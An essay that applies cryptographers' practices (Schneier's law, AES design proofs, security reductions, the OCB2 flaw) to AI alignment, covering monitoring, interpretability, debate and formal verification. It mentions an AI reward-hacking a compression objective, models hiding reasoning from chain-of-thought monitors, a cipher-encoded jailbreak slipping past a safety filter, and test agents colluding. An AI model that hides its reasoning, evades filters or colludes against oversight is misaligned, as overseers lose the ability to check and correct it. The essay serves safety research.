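In 2006 Schneier turned his law into a test for anyone who presents a security system and says they believe it is secure. He asks what they have broken, because the belief means little if they have broken nothing. Yudkowsky proposes the same test for anyone who claims expertise in AI safety. They should have a record of finding flaws in other people's proposals, preferably where the flaws can be demonstrated and not just argued about.

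One of his examples concerns the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its observations would be motivated to do science and make art. Both reveal patterns, which make data easier to compress. But Yudkowsky points out that the AI could score far higher by building a device that encrypts an endless string of zeros and later reveals the key. The encrypted string looks random and can't be compressed until the key is revealed, when it can be compressed to almost nothing. Yudkowsky suspects that Schmidhuber didn't search hard for outcomes that would score higher than the ones he liked, much as the XOR programmer didn't search hard for an attack.

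One commenter doubted that the test carries over. In cipher design, "we couldn't break it" is generally the best possible result, so skill at breaking things is essential. In most of the rest of cryptography, people can make stronger claims, often with proofs, and the commenter expected the same of alignment. Such proofs would be a good reason to drop the test, but alignment researchers don't have them for the systems that companies deploy. For now their evidence is mostly that testers looked for bad behavior and didn't find it, so they are in the same position as cipher designers. A company that retrains its model after each failed test, until the tests stop finding anything, is also uncomfortably similar to Schneier's client with his fourth version.

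### What AI companies publish

The leading AI companies publish a good deal about how they want their models to behave. Anthropic has released the constitution it trains its Claude models to follow, OpenAI has released its Model Spec, and both companies report safety test results when they launch a model. They generally withhold the parameters, or weights, of their strongest models, most of the training data, and the details of how they train them. Outsiders can attack the finished model by sending it prompts, but they can't repeat its training with one step removed, which would be the closest equivalent to breaking a simplified Twofish.

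Some of this secrecy is commercial, but there is also a safety argument for it. Anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards away, and detailed instructions for training a well-behaved model also explain how to train a capable one. Yudkowsky accepts that some discoveries about building advanced AI should stay private, though he argues that safety schemes should be shared with outside experts. However, the same training run often produces both the capability and the good behavior, so it is hard to publish the method for one without the other.

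Kerckhoffs's principle can still help to distinguish between kinds of secrets. Test questions resemble keys because they lose their value once they leak into training data, but a company can replace them. A monitoring system that works only while its design is kept secret from the model resembles a secret cipher. Papers about monitoring are widely available online and therefore probably in the training data, so a careful designer would assume that the model has learned how the system works.

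### Advice without a standard

Wei Dai's *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025) applies the cryptographers' rule to the philosophy behind alignment. Metaethics asks what values are and whether anything makes a moral claim true, and some alignment researchers rely on their own answers when they decide what an AI should aim for. As an intern in a software company's cryptography department, Dai had to attack a random number generator that an employee elsewhere in the company had invented and wanted to use in a product. Dai broke it quickly despite having no experience with that kind of codebreaking, and the inventor abandoned it for an established algorithm.

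Dai thinks people are just as overconfident in philosophy, but that it is much harder to show them that they are. A clean attack on a cipher proves that it is insecure, while a critic of a moral theory can usually only derive a conclusion that seems wrong, and a determined believer can accept that conclusion and keep the theory.

One reader objected that the warning would discourage the people whose job is to come up with new theories. Dai replied that people should keep inventing, but should not build highly consequential systems on an idea without extensive review and a consensus that it is sound. Others asked what the analogy recommended, since every well-studied theory in metaethics has known problems too. This objection is harder to answer, and it applies to alignment methods as much as to metaethics. Schneier (1999), in *Crypto-Gram*, compared using a homemade cipher to a doctor prescribing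 tortilla-chip powder when there are antibiotics with decades of research behind them. Alignment has no method as well established as those antibiotics. RLHF is public and widely used but poorly understood, and popularity is weak evidence of security, since MIFARE Classic had 85 percent of the market and was still insecure.

Without a vetted standard, a company can't use Dai's rule to choose a method. Taken literally, the rule prohibits building very powerful systems on any current method, which is an argument for waiting. A company that refuses to wait can still prefer methods that outsiders have attacked heavily, since it will at least know some of the ways they fail. Kerckhoffs was in a similar position in 1883. He had shown how to break the ciphers of his day but had no standard to replace them, only a list of requirements. The US government adopted its first public standard cipher, DES,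 in 1977.

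## Building a design that others can analyse

Publishing a cipher doesn't guarantee that outsiders can judge it. DES had eight tables of numbers at its core, and for 17 years its designers did not explain how they had chosen them. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen gave a reason for each component of Rijndael, the cipher that became AES, and made simplicity one of their three design criteria, alongside speed and resistance to every known attack. The design is simple enough that they could prove in a few pages a limit on one important kind of attack.

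### One round of AES

AES-128 arranges its 128-bit block as a grid of 16 bytes, four rows by four columns. A byte is eight bits, or a number from 0 to 255. The cipher XORs the grid with some key material and then applies ten rounds. Each round has four steps, under names that Daemen and Rijmen (2003), in *Note on naming*, recommended in place of their original ones:

1. SubBytes replaces each byte with another by looking it up in a fixed table of 256 entries, called an S-box.
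2. ShiftRows slides the second row along by one place, the third by two and the fourth by three, with bytes that fall off one end returning at the other. The four bytes of any column end up in four different columns.
3. MixColumns combines the four bytes of each column, so that each new byte depends on all four old ones.
4. AddRoundKey XORs the grid with a round key, 128 bits that the cipher computes from the main key.

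If two inputs differ in a single byte, they differ in four bytes after one round and in all 16 after two. The last round leaves out MixColumns, which makes no difference to security.

The S-box is the only step that isn't linear. The others XOR bits together in fixed patterns. An attacker could write a cipher made entirely of such steps as a set of linear equations and solve them for the key.

### Following a difference

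Differential cryptanalysis, the subject of Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), avoids the unknown key by following a pair of inputs. The attacker chooses two inputs with a particular difference (their XOR) and tracks that difference through the cipher. AddRoundKey doesn't change this difference, because (a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) is a XOR b. ShiftRows and MixColumns change it in ways the attacker can calculate exactly.

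Only the S-box makes the result uncertain. The inputs 0 and 1 have a difference of 1, and so do 2 and 3. The AES S-box turns 0 and 1 into 99 and 124, whose difference is 31, but it turns 2 and 3 into 119 and 123, whose difference is 12. The attacker can't see which values reach the S-box, so they have to guess the output difference. For any input difference, the best guess is right for at most 4 of the 256 possible inputs, a probability of 2^-6, as the textbook chapter *AES Security and the Wide Trail Strategy* explains.

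A series of such bets, round after round, is called a trail. The attacker looks for a likely trail through nearly all the rounds and obtains encryptions of many pairs with the right starting difference. The attacker then guesses part of the last round key, uses it to undo the last round, and counts how often the predicted difference appears. If enough pairs follow the trail, the correct guess should produce that difference more often than the wrong ones.

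### Counting to 25

An S-box is active if a difference reaches it. Each active S-box multiplies the trail's probability by at most 1/64, so a designer wants every trail to have many active S-boxes. AES achieves this through a property of MixColumns. If a column contains any difference, the differing bytes before and after the step total at least five. For example, one differing byte always becomes four, and two become at least three.

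If the attacker starts with one differing byte, one S-box is active in the first round. MixColumns turns that byte into four, so the second round has four active S-boxes. ShiftRows then sends the four bytes to different columns, and MixColumns spreads them to all 16 bytes for the third round. At best for the attacker, the next MixColumns reduces the four differing bytes in each column to one, which leaves four active S-boxes in the fourth round. The total over four rounds is 1 + 4 + 16 + 4 = 25 active S-boxes.

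Daemen and Rijmen proved that every four-round trail has at least 25 active S-boxes. Their proof starts with any column that contains a difference when it enters MixColumns in the second round. At least five of its bytes differ, counting those before and after the step. ShiftRows brought the differing input bytes from different columns of the first round's output, and in the third round it moves the differing output bytes to different columns. At least five columns with a difference therefore pass through MixColumns in the first and third rounds combined. Each of these columns also has at least five differing bytes, counting before and after MixColumns, and each byte corresponds to a separate active S-box, which gives at least 25 in total.

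A four-round trail therefore has a probability of at most (2^-6)^25, or 2^-150. Since there are 2^128 possible inputs, there are 2^127 pairs with any given difference. Even if an attacker had all of them encrypted, the chance that any pair followed the trail would be at most about 2^-23, or one in eight million. An eight-round trail has a probability of at most 2^-300.

### Attacks outside the count

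Daemen and Rijmen wrote in *The Wide Trail Design Strategy* (2001) that this approach is sound but does not prove security. Multiplying the probabilities treats the S-boxes as independent, which is only approximately true. The limit also applies only to individual trails, but many trails can share the same start and end, and an attacker who looks only at those two points benefits from all of them together. The attacker would need about eight million trails, each as likely as the limit allows, to reach a useful probability. Daemen and Rijmen argued that an attacker could not predict when trails would combine in this way because it depends on the key, but they left open whether trails cluster in ciphers like AES.

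Other attacks don't use trails of this kind. Daemen, Rijmen and Lars Knudsen published one of them, the Square attack, in their 1997 paper on Square, an earlier cipher. The attacker takes 256 inputs that are identical except in one byte, which takes each possible value once. After three rounds, XORing together the 256 versions of any byte in the grid gives zero, whatever the key. The attacker guesses a byte of the fourth round key, undoes that part of the round, and checks whether the XOR is zero. A wrong guess passes about one time in 256. Extended to six rounds, the attack needs 2^32 chosen inputs and 2^72 encryptions, and it works equally well with any S-box.

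The designers also misjudged one type of attack. They considered it "very improbable" that an attacker could exploit several related keys, but *Related-key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2009) presented a related-key attack on the full AES-256. The count of 25 active S-boxes assumes that both inputs are encrypted with the same key, so that the key cancels out. With two different keys, the attacker can use a difference between the round keys to cancel a difference in the grid, so fewer S-boxes become active.

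### The security margin

Daemen and Rijmen did not rely on the count alone to choose the number of rounds. They took the longest version of AES-128 that anyone could attack faster than by trying every key, which had six rounds, and added four. As two rounds are enough to spread a change over the whole grid, this amounts to an extra full mixing at each end of the cipher. The best attacks now reach seven rounds, including the one that Anthropic's researchers found with an AI model in July 2026, so in more than 25 years the security margin has shrunk from four rounds to three. (This leaves out the biclique attack on all ten rounds, which saves very little work.)

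Rounds are a crude measure, though. *Practical Key Recovery Attacks on AES-256 Variants*, by Biryukov, Dunkelman and colleagues, lists two ways to estimate a margin. One compares the best attack on the full cipher with the resources an attacker could have, and the other counts how many rounds an attacker could break in practice. The seven-round attack is far from practical, so AES-128 has a wider margin by the second method. But the number of rounds that can be broken in practice can change quickly. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a standard cipher for low-power devices, took 2^86 operations. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model had found a 13-round attack that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

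Daemen and Rijmen designed AES so that the number of rounds could change in case of security problems. If its security margin ever looked too thin, users could add rounds, though the cipher would run somewhat slower.

### Where the numbers come from

A designer who fills a table with unexplained numbers might have picked ones that create a secret weakness. Cryptographers therefore prefer constants with an obvious origin, such as the first digits of π. Digits starting millions of places into π would be less reassuring, because the designer could have tried many starting points. The AES S-box comes from a short formula, which takes the reciprocal of the byte in a number system with 256 elements, applies a simple linear step, and adds a constant. The designers chose the constant so that no byte would map to itself.

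They wrote that anyone who still suspected a trapdoor could replace the table. With a randomly chosen table, an attacker's best bet would typically succeed with probability between 2^-5 and 2^-4, instead of 2^-6. The upper limit on a trail's probability would then be between 2^-125 and 2^-100 over four rounds, but still no more than 2^-200 over eight. The table is a poor place to hide a trapdoor because the security of AES against this attack depends mostly on how its parts fit together.

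People who used DES had no such reassurance. IBM developed it around 1974 with technical advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the government published the whole algorithm, including eight S-boxes that each turn six bits into four. It did not explain why the numbers in the S-boxes were chosen, and many people suspected a trapdoor.

Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, gave the reasons in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He wrote that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974, some 15 years before anyone published it, and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

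One criterion allowed at most eight of the 32 input pairs with any given difference to produce the same output difference, so an attacker could predict an S-box's output difference with a probability of at most one in four. Other criteria forced differences to spread. The best remaining trail activates three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, with a combined probability of 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. An attacker has to follow it through 12 of the 16 rounds. Six of those 12 are active, so the overall probability is about 2^-47. This agrees with Biham and Shamir's estimate that their attack on DES needs 2^47 chosen inputs, about a petabyte of data.

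So the secrecy had hidden a strength, but it still did harm. Other designers kept building ciphers without knowing about the attack, and cryptanalysts used early forms of it against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Coppersmith also recalled that the criteria had left out a condition that would have made DES more resistant to linear cryptanalysis, a later attack that exploits approximate linear relationships between input and output bits. Outsiders can now check that the tables meet the criteria he listed, but not that those were the only criteria. In *DES S-box Generator*, De Meyer and Vaudenay still call IBM's method of generating the tables a mystery.

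### Designed mess and trained mess

Shared-key ciphers are messy on purpose. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical problem with a neat structure, because the private key has to undo what the public key does, and an attacker may find a way to exploit that structure. A shared-key cipher doesn't need this structure, so its designers can combine fast operations until nobody can untangle the result. An attacker can't untangle ten rounds of AES, but the rounds are built from simple parts, and anyone can calculate how each part affects the difference between two inputs.

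A neural network has dozens of layers that, like the rounds of AES, alternate linear mixing with a simple non-linear function. But Daemen and Rijmen chose the coefficients of MixColumns, which are all 1, 2 or 3, so that the rule of five would hold. In a large language model, training sets billions of coefficients, and nobody could explain why any one of them has the value it does.

Multiplying bounds across layers is also less helpful for a neural network than multiplying probabilities across rounds is for AES. In AES, every active S-box makes a trail less likely, so the product shrinks with each round. The simplest comparable limit for a network is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a small change in its input. If each of 50 layers could double a change, the limit would be 2^50, or about 10^15, which is too large to rule anything out.

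### Reading a trained network

After a network has been trained, interpretability researchers try to work out what its parts do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features representing Texas in the steps leading to the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that they had understood this step. However, the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only a small part of the computation. It also explains one prompt at a time, whereas the count of 25 covers every pair of inputs to AES.

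Another approach is to make the network legible from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models in which almost all the parameters had to be zero, so that each part connected to only a few others. They then removed the parts each task didn't need. On simple tasks, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predict text equally well. One circuit, which a person can follow by hand, closes a quotation in program code with the matching mark. It detects whether the opening mark was single or double and copies that information to the end.

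This is closer to how cryptographers work, but such networks need far more computing power to be equally capable. Gao and colleagues did not know how to keep them legible beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

Developers have had an easier option, which is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommended checking this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

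The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, although this was still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

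These tests measure what models can do, not how often they hide their reasoning in ordinary use. But we can no longer assume that a model which wrote nothing down did no difficult thinking. The trend will probably continue, because developers are trying to improve text prediction in the first stage of training, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction to better unwritten reasoning.

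### Randomised smoothing

The closest equivalent in machine learning to the AES count is randomised smoothing, which gives a guarantee without anyone having to understand the network. It protects image classifiers against adversarial examples, pictures that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the model gets them wrong. In the version from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, it works as follows:

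1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Have the network classify each copy, and return the most common answer.
3. Estimate p, the probability that the network gives this answer for a noisy copy, and calculate the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies.

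If p is above one half, no alteration smaller than R can change the most common answer. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99 percent, R is about 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16.

The guarantee holds because, if the alteration is small compared with the noise, most noisy copies of the altered picture could equally have come from the original. So no network, however complicated, can give very different average answers for the two pictures.

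On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues classified 49 percent of pictures correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71 percent by cleaning up each noisy copy with an image-generating model before classifying it. But a radius of 0.5 is small. An alteration of that size, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 pixel values of a typical input picture, would change each value by a third of one step on the usual 256-step scale.

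More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The radius is also limited because developers can only estimate p by sampling. If a developer runs the network on 100,000 noisy copies of one picture and gets the same answer every time, they can still guarantee a radius of only about 3.8σ with 99.9 percent confidence. As with AES, an attacker can also use an attack that the guarantee doesn't cover. Rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object usually changes the pixels far more than the radius allows.

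Language models are harder to protect in this way, since an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a narrower guarantee against attackers who add gibberish to the end of a forbidden request. A filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last word-piece, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20. It blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful. Adding up to 20 word-pieces can't hide a request that the filter would catch on its own, because one of the versions is that original request. But the filter may not recognise any version as harmful if the attacker writes the request in a substitution cipher, as Fairoze and colleagues did.

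## Proving security and finding what the proof leaves out

The count of 25 active S-boxes limits one kind of attack on AES. Cryptographers would prefer a guarantee against every attack, including those nobody has thought of. For many schemes they can get one, but only by assuming that some problem is hard to solve. The proof, called a reduction, shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve that problem.

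Nobody knows how to prove security without the assumption. An unconditional proof that a cipher with short, reusable keys resists every efficient attack would also prove that P is not equal to NP, a famous open question in computer science. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out that whether public-key encryption can be secure at all is an open mathematical problem.

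### A reduction for counter mode

AES encrypts a single block of 128 bits, so longer messages need a mode of operation, a rule for using the cipher repeatedly. In counter mode, the sender picks a random starting value and combines it with 1, 2, 3, and so on. The sender encrypts each result with the block cipher and XORs the outputs with the successive blocks of the message. The receiver gets the starting value along with the ciphertext, computes the same outputs, and XORs them with the ciphertext to recover the message.

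The lecture notes *Security of the Counter Mode* prove counter mode secure in a game where the attacker submits messages, gets back either their encryptions or random strings, and has to tell which. The attacker's advantage in this game runs from 0 to 1 and is the difference between how often it answers "encryption" when given encryptions and how often it does so when given random strings.

Suppose that some attacker does well at this game. A tester can then use that attacker to attack the block cipher:

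1. The tester receives a sealed box, which contains either the cipher with a secret key or a random function that gives a fresh random output for every new input. The tester has to find out which.
2. The tester runs the attacker. Whenever the attacker submits a message, the tester encrypts it in counter mode, using the box in place of the cipher.
3. The tester gives the attacker's final answer as their own.

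If the box contains the cipher, the attacker sees genuine counter mode. If it contains a random function, the stream is perfectly random, and the attacker has nothing to work with unless the same input goes into the box twice. (A repeated input would produce the same piece of stream twice, the fault that attackers could provoke in TETRA radios.) Inputs within one message always differ, and two inputs from different messages match with probability 1/2^n, where n is the block size in bits. With s blocks in total there are about s²/2 pairs, so the chance of any repeat is at most s²/2^(n+1). Therefore:

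advantage against counter mode ≤ advantage against the block cipher + s²/2^(n+1)

The tester does hardly any more work than the attacker, so an efficient attack on counter mode that did better than the second term would give an efficient attack on AES itself. Cryptographers have been trying to find such an attack on AES for more than 25 years.

The second term shows how much data a user can safely encrypt with one key. For AES, n is 128. After 2^40 blocks, or 16 tebibytes, the term is 2^80/2^129 = 2^-49, about one in 560 trillion. For a cipher with 64-bit blocks, the term reaches one half after only 2^32 blocks, or 32 gibibytes.

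The real figures are slightly worse because a block cipher is not quite a random function. With a given key, it never turns two different inputs into the same output, whereas a random function eventually does. Correcting for this adds another term of about the same size. The AES figure becomes 2^-48, which is still tiny, but the limit for 64-bit blocks becomes 1, which rules nothing out.

### Sweet32

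An attacker can do about as well as the limit allows. If someone encrypts a long message of identical blocks in counter mode, the ciphertext blocks will all be different, whereas 2^(n/2) random n-bit blocks would contain a match about 39 percent of the time. The attacker can use this difference only to tell that the blocks aren't random, and recovering an unknown message takes much more work.

The older CBC mode has the same limit but leaks more when a user exceeds it. CBC XORs each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. If two ciphertext blocks match, the inputs to the cipher must have matched too, so an eavesdropper can calculate the XOR of the two message blocks. An eavesdropper who knows one block can then read the other. Bhargavan and Leurent (2016) exploited this in the Sweet32 attack, described in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*.

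Bhargavan and Leurent ran a script in a browser that repeatedly sent a website requests containing the same secret login cookie. The connection used 3DES, a strengthened form of DES that keeps its 64-bit blocks. They captured 785 gigabytes in 38 hours, which should contain a few hundred matches, and recovered the cookie. They needed far more than 32 gigabytes because a match is only useful if it pairs part of the cookie with text the attacker knows. Almost 90 percent of secure web servers still supported 3DES at the time, although only 1 to 2 percent of connections used it.

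The proofs were correct, but they guaranteed nothing at that volume of data. Cryptographers had known about the attack in theory for years, but practitioners disregarded it because nobody had carried it out against a mainstream protocol. The international standards body ISO had even told users that up to 2^(n/2) blocks per key were safe, although the chance of a match at that point is 39 percent. Bhargavan and Leurent advised changing keys much earlier. Changing them after 2^(n/2 − 16) blocks limits the chance of a match under any one key to about 2^-32, but for a 64-bit cipher this means a new key every 512 kibibytes.

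### True proofs that mislead

A reduction is useful only if its assumption holds. Counter mode with DES satisfies the same inequality as counter mode with AES. But DES keys have only 56 bits, so an attacker can try them all and gain an advantage close to 1 against the cipher. The inequality is then true but gives no useful bound. Cryptographers therefore keep testing their assumptions, as they did in 2026 with the lattice assumptions behind some post-quantum schemes.

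The definition of the game can also omit something that attackers do. Usually, the attacker may submit any message made of bits. But a neural network accepts any numbers as input, so an attacker can set a "bit" to 0.5 if the cipher is built as a neural network. According to a paper abstract that Schneier reproduces in *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems*, such inputs can very quickly break the natural ways of building block ciphers as neural networks. The original cipher may still be secure under the usual definition, which covers only inputs made of bits.

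Sometimes the assumption and the game are both reasonable, but the bound is too loose for the key sizes people use. A common way to sign a message is to hash it and apply RSA to the result. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proved in the 1990s that anyone who could forge these signatures could also break RSA, if the hash function behaves like a random function. But their reduction loses a factor equal to the number of hashes the forger computes. If a forger can compute 2^60 hashes, RSA needs about 188 bits of security for the proof to guarantee 128 bits for the signatures, which would require keys of roughly 7,680 bits instead of the usual 3,072. Later proofs reduced the loss, but people generally chose key sizes without accounting for it.

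### The error in OCB2

Proofs can also be wrong. OCB2, which Rogaway published in 2004, is a mode of operation that encrypts a message and adds a tag, a short code that shows whether anyone has altered the message. It came with a proof that breaking it would mean breaking the underlying block cipher, and ISO included it in a standard in 2009. In 2018, Inoue and Minematsu showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* how to forge a message after seeing a single encryption.

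For each message, OCB2 encrypts a number that the sender uses only once, and calls the secret result L. From L it derives masks called 2L, 4L, 6L and so on, in a number system where addition is XOR, so 6L equals 4L ⊕ 2L (⊕ stands for XOR). Let E be the cipher and k the block that encodes the number 128, the length of a full block. The simplest forgery works like this:

1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt two blocks, k and any block M. The ciphertext is C1 = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ k) and C2 = M ⊕ E(4L ⊕ k).
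2. The attacker sends the receiver a message of one block, C1 ⊕ k, with the same once-only number and with M ⊕ C2 as its tag.
3. The receiver treats this block as the last in its message. OCB2 handles the last block differently, so the receiver decrypts it by XORing it with E(2L ⊕ k), and gets 2L ⊕ k.
4. The receiver calculates the correct tag for this message, which is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ k). This equals E(4L ⊕ k), which is M ⊕ C2, so the receiver accepts the forgery.

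The attack always succeeds, whatever the block cipher, and the attacker only has to compute a few XORs.

Rogaway's proof had two parts. The first showed that the cipher with its masks behaves like an ideal cipher, as long as nobody processes the same input both with and without the outer mask. The second showed that OCB2 would be secure if it used an ideal cipher. Both parts were correct, but OCB2 did not always meet the first part's condition. In the forgery, E(2L ⊕ k) has an outer mask in step 1 and none in step 3, because the attacker has turned the first block of one message into the last block of another. Rogaway's paper stated the condition, but nobody checked it against messages an attacker might invent.

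Inoue and Minematsu were rereading the proof for educational purposes when they noticed what seemed to be a tiny flaw. They believed that OCB2 was secure and tried several times to repair the proof before they realised that they had an attack. In their first report, they held that OCB2 still kept messages secret. Less than three weeks later, other cryptographers had shown how to decrypt messages too. In a November 2018 post, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein called the story "terrifying" and noted that for years Rogaway had been recommending the later OCB3, which seemed safe. In January 2019 the responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), announced that OCB2 should no longer be used, and ISO removed it from the standard that year.

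OCB2 had been public for 14 years, and many experts had studied it. They probably trusted the proof too much to look for such a simple attack. An analysis published in 2013 even included a purported proof that OCB2 was secure under weaker assumptions. But the original proof also led Inoue and Minematsu to the flaw, because it contained an explicit condition that they could check. It also made a repair easy. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2: Attacks on Authenticity and Confidentiality*, Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) proposed repairs that are provably secure. One fix is to use the outer mask on the last block too, which takes one extra XOR. Computer-checked analysis is meant to catch forgotten conditions of this kind, and researchers have used it on TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic.

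### The argument over provable security

In the year that OCB2 appeared, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes published *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, a critique of the whole approach. They preferred the word "argument" to "proof", which suggests complete certainty and reasoning so technical that outsiders needn't try to follow it. They thought that cryptographers paid too little attention to loose bounds, and that trying to tighten them could lead designers astray. For example, the large loss in the proof for hashed RSA signatures disappears if the signer adds one random bit to each message before hashing it. They doubted that this bit makes forgery any harder in practice, which would mean that the loss was a weakness of the older proof and not of the older scheme.

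Menezes also found a case where a proof had made a protocol less safe. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk proposed HMQV, a faster version of a protocol for agreeing on keys. The older protocol checked that incoming public keys were valid, but Krawczyk omitted this check because his proof seemed to show it was unnecessary. Menezes found a mistake in the proof and attacks that the check would have prevented.

Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood what theoretical cryptography does. He thought it almost ridiculous to have to defend rigorous analysis. Ivan Damgård was more moderate. He wrote in 2007 that theorists and practitioners both often overlook what a security proof means for real systems, and urged them to think about it more carefully.

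The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes did not recommend going back to designs with no analysis, and Goldreich did not claim that a reduction guarantees anything about a system outside its definitions. HMQV and OCB2 support the critics on one practical point, that a new proof needs the same hostile reading as a new cipher. But a reduction greatly narrows the search for attacks. An unproved mode might have a flaw anywhere, whereas someone who wants to break counter mode can attack the block cipher, exceed the data limit, or look for something outside the game, such as a sender who reuses starting values.

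### Debate as an interactive proof

Alignment researchers can't yet write a reduction for a language model, but they have borrowed the interactive proof from the same theory. In an interactive proof, a weak judge questions a much stronger prover who might be lying. *AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a version with two provers. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human who couldn't have answered it alone decides who won. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so the human can judge the debate.

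Suppose one system claims to know the result of a calculation with a million steps, too many for the judge to repeat, and the other system disputes the result. The judge asks the first system for the calculation's value at the halfway point. If the second system disputes that value too, the error must be in the first half; otherwise, it must be in the second. They keep halving the disputed part, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

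Irving and colleagues showed that debate can, in principle, greatly expand the set of problems a judge can settle. A judge with limited time can check answers to problems in NP by reading a written proof from one prover. If two provers debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes working out who wins in many board games. A written proof that White can force a win would have to cover every possible reply by Black, but in a debate the two sides play only one game. In a small experiment, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them.

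Perfect play is a very strong assumption, because it may require an impossible amount of computation. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras weakened it in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocols, the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. But the protocols assume that the task can be broken into steps that are each either an ordinary calculation or a question for a human. If people answer these questions inconsistently, small changes in the probability of each answer must also not affect the final result too much.

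Real arguments don't always come in steps that the honest side can check. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater could support a false conclusion with a long list of claims. The honest debater would know that at least one was wrong, but neither side could find out which. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave a protocol for handling such arguments. One debater splits the claim into smaller claims, the other estimates the probability that each is true, and the first must then say which estimate is wrong and in which direction. The honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that tiny errors in these probabilities would not change it.

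These theorems have the same structure as a reduction. They turn trust in a judge's answers to small questions into trust in the answer to a large one, just as the counter-mode proof turns trust in AES into trust in a long encryption. But people have spent thousands of hours attacking AES, and nobody has tested human judgement this way on the questions that matter here. If people always make the same mistake on some kind of small question, a dishonest debater can steer every argument towards questions of that kind.

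The theorems also describe what the best strategies would achieve, but training might not find those strategies. Finally, each debater must gain by exposing the other, but two copies of one model might do better by cooperating, as OpenAI's supposedly separate test agents did in July 2026.

### Formally verified AI

Some researchers want to prove the safety of the AI system itself, or of whatever it controls. In formal verification, which programmers already use for critical software, a computer checks a proof that a program meets an exact specification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a small example with AI. His group trained a neural network to add numbers, used an automated method to extract the algorithm it had learned, and wrote that algorithm as an ordinary program. They proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the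 training data. Tegmark argues that it should be illegal to build AI with general human abilities without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

This avoids the difficulty of analysing a trained network, because people can run the verified program and discard the network. But unlike addition, being helpful and harmless has no exact definition.

A broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI's actions meet the specification within that model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that such a proof concerns symbols and not the world. His example is the 2021 landing of the Mars rover Perseverance. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the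 landing software had no internal faults, but this did not cover the parachute or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

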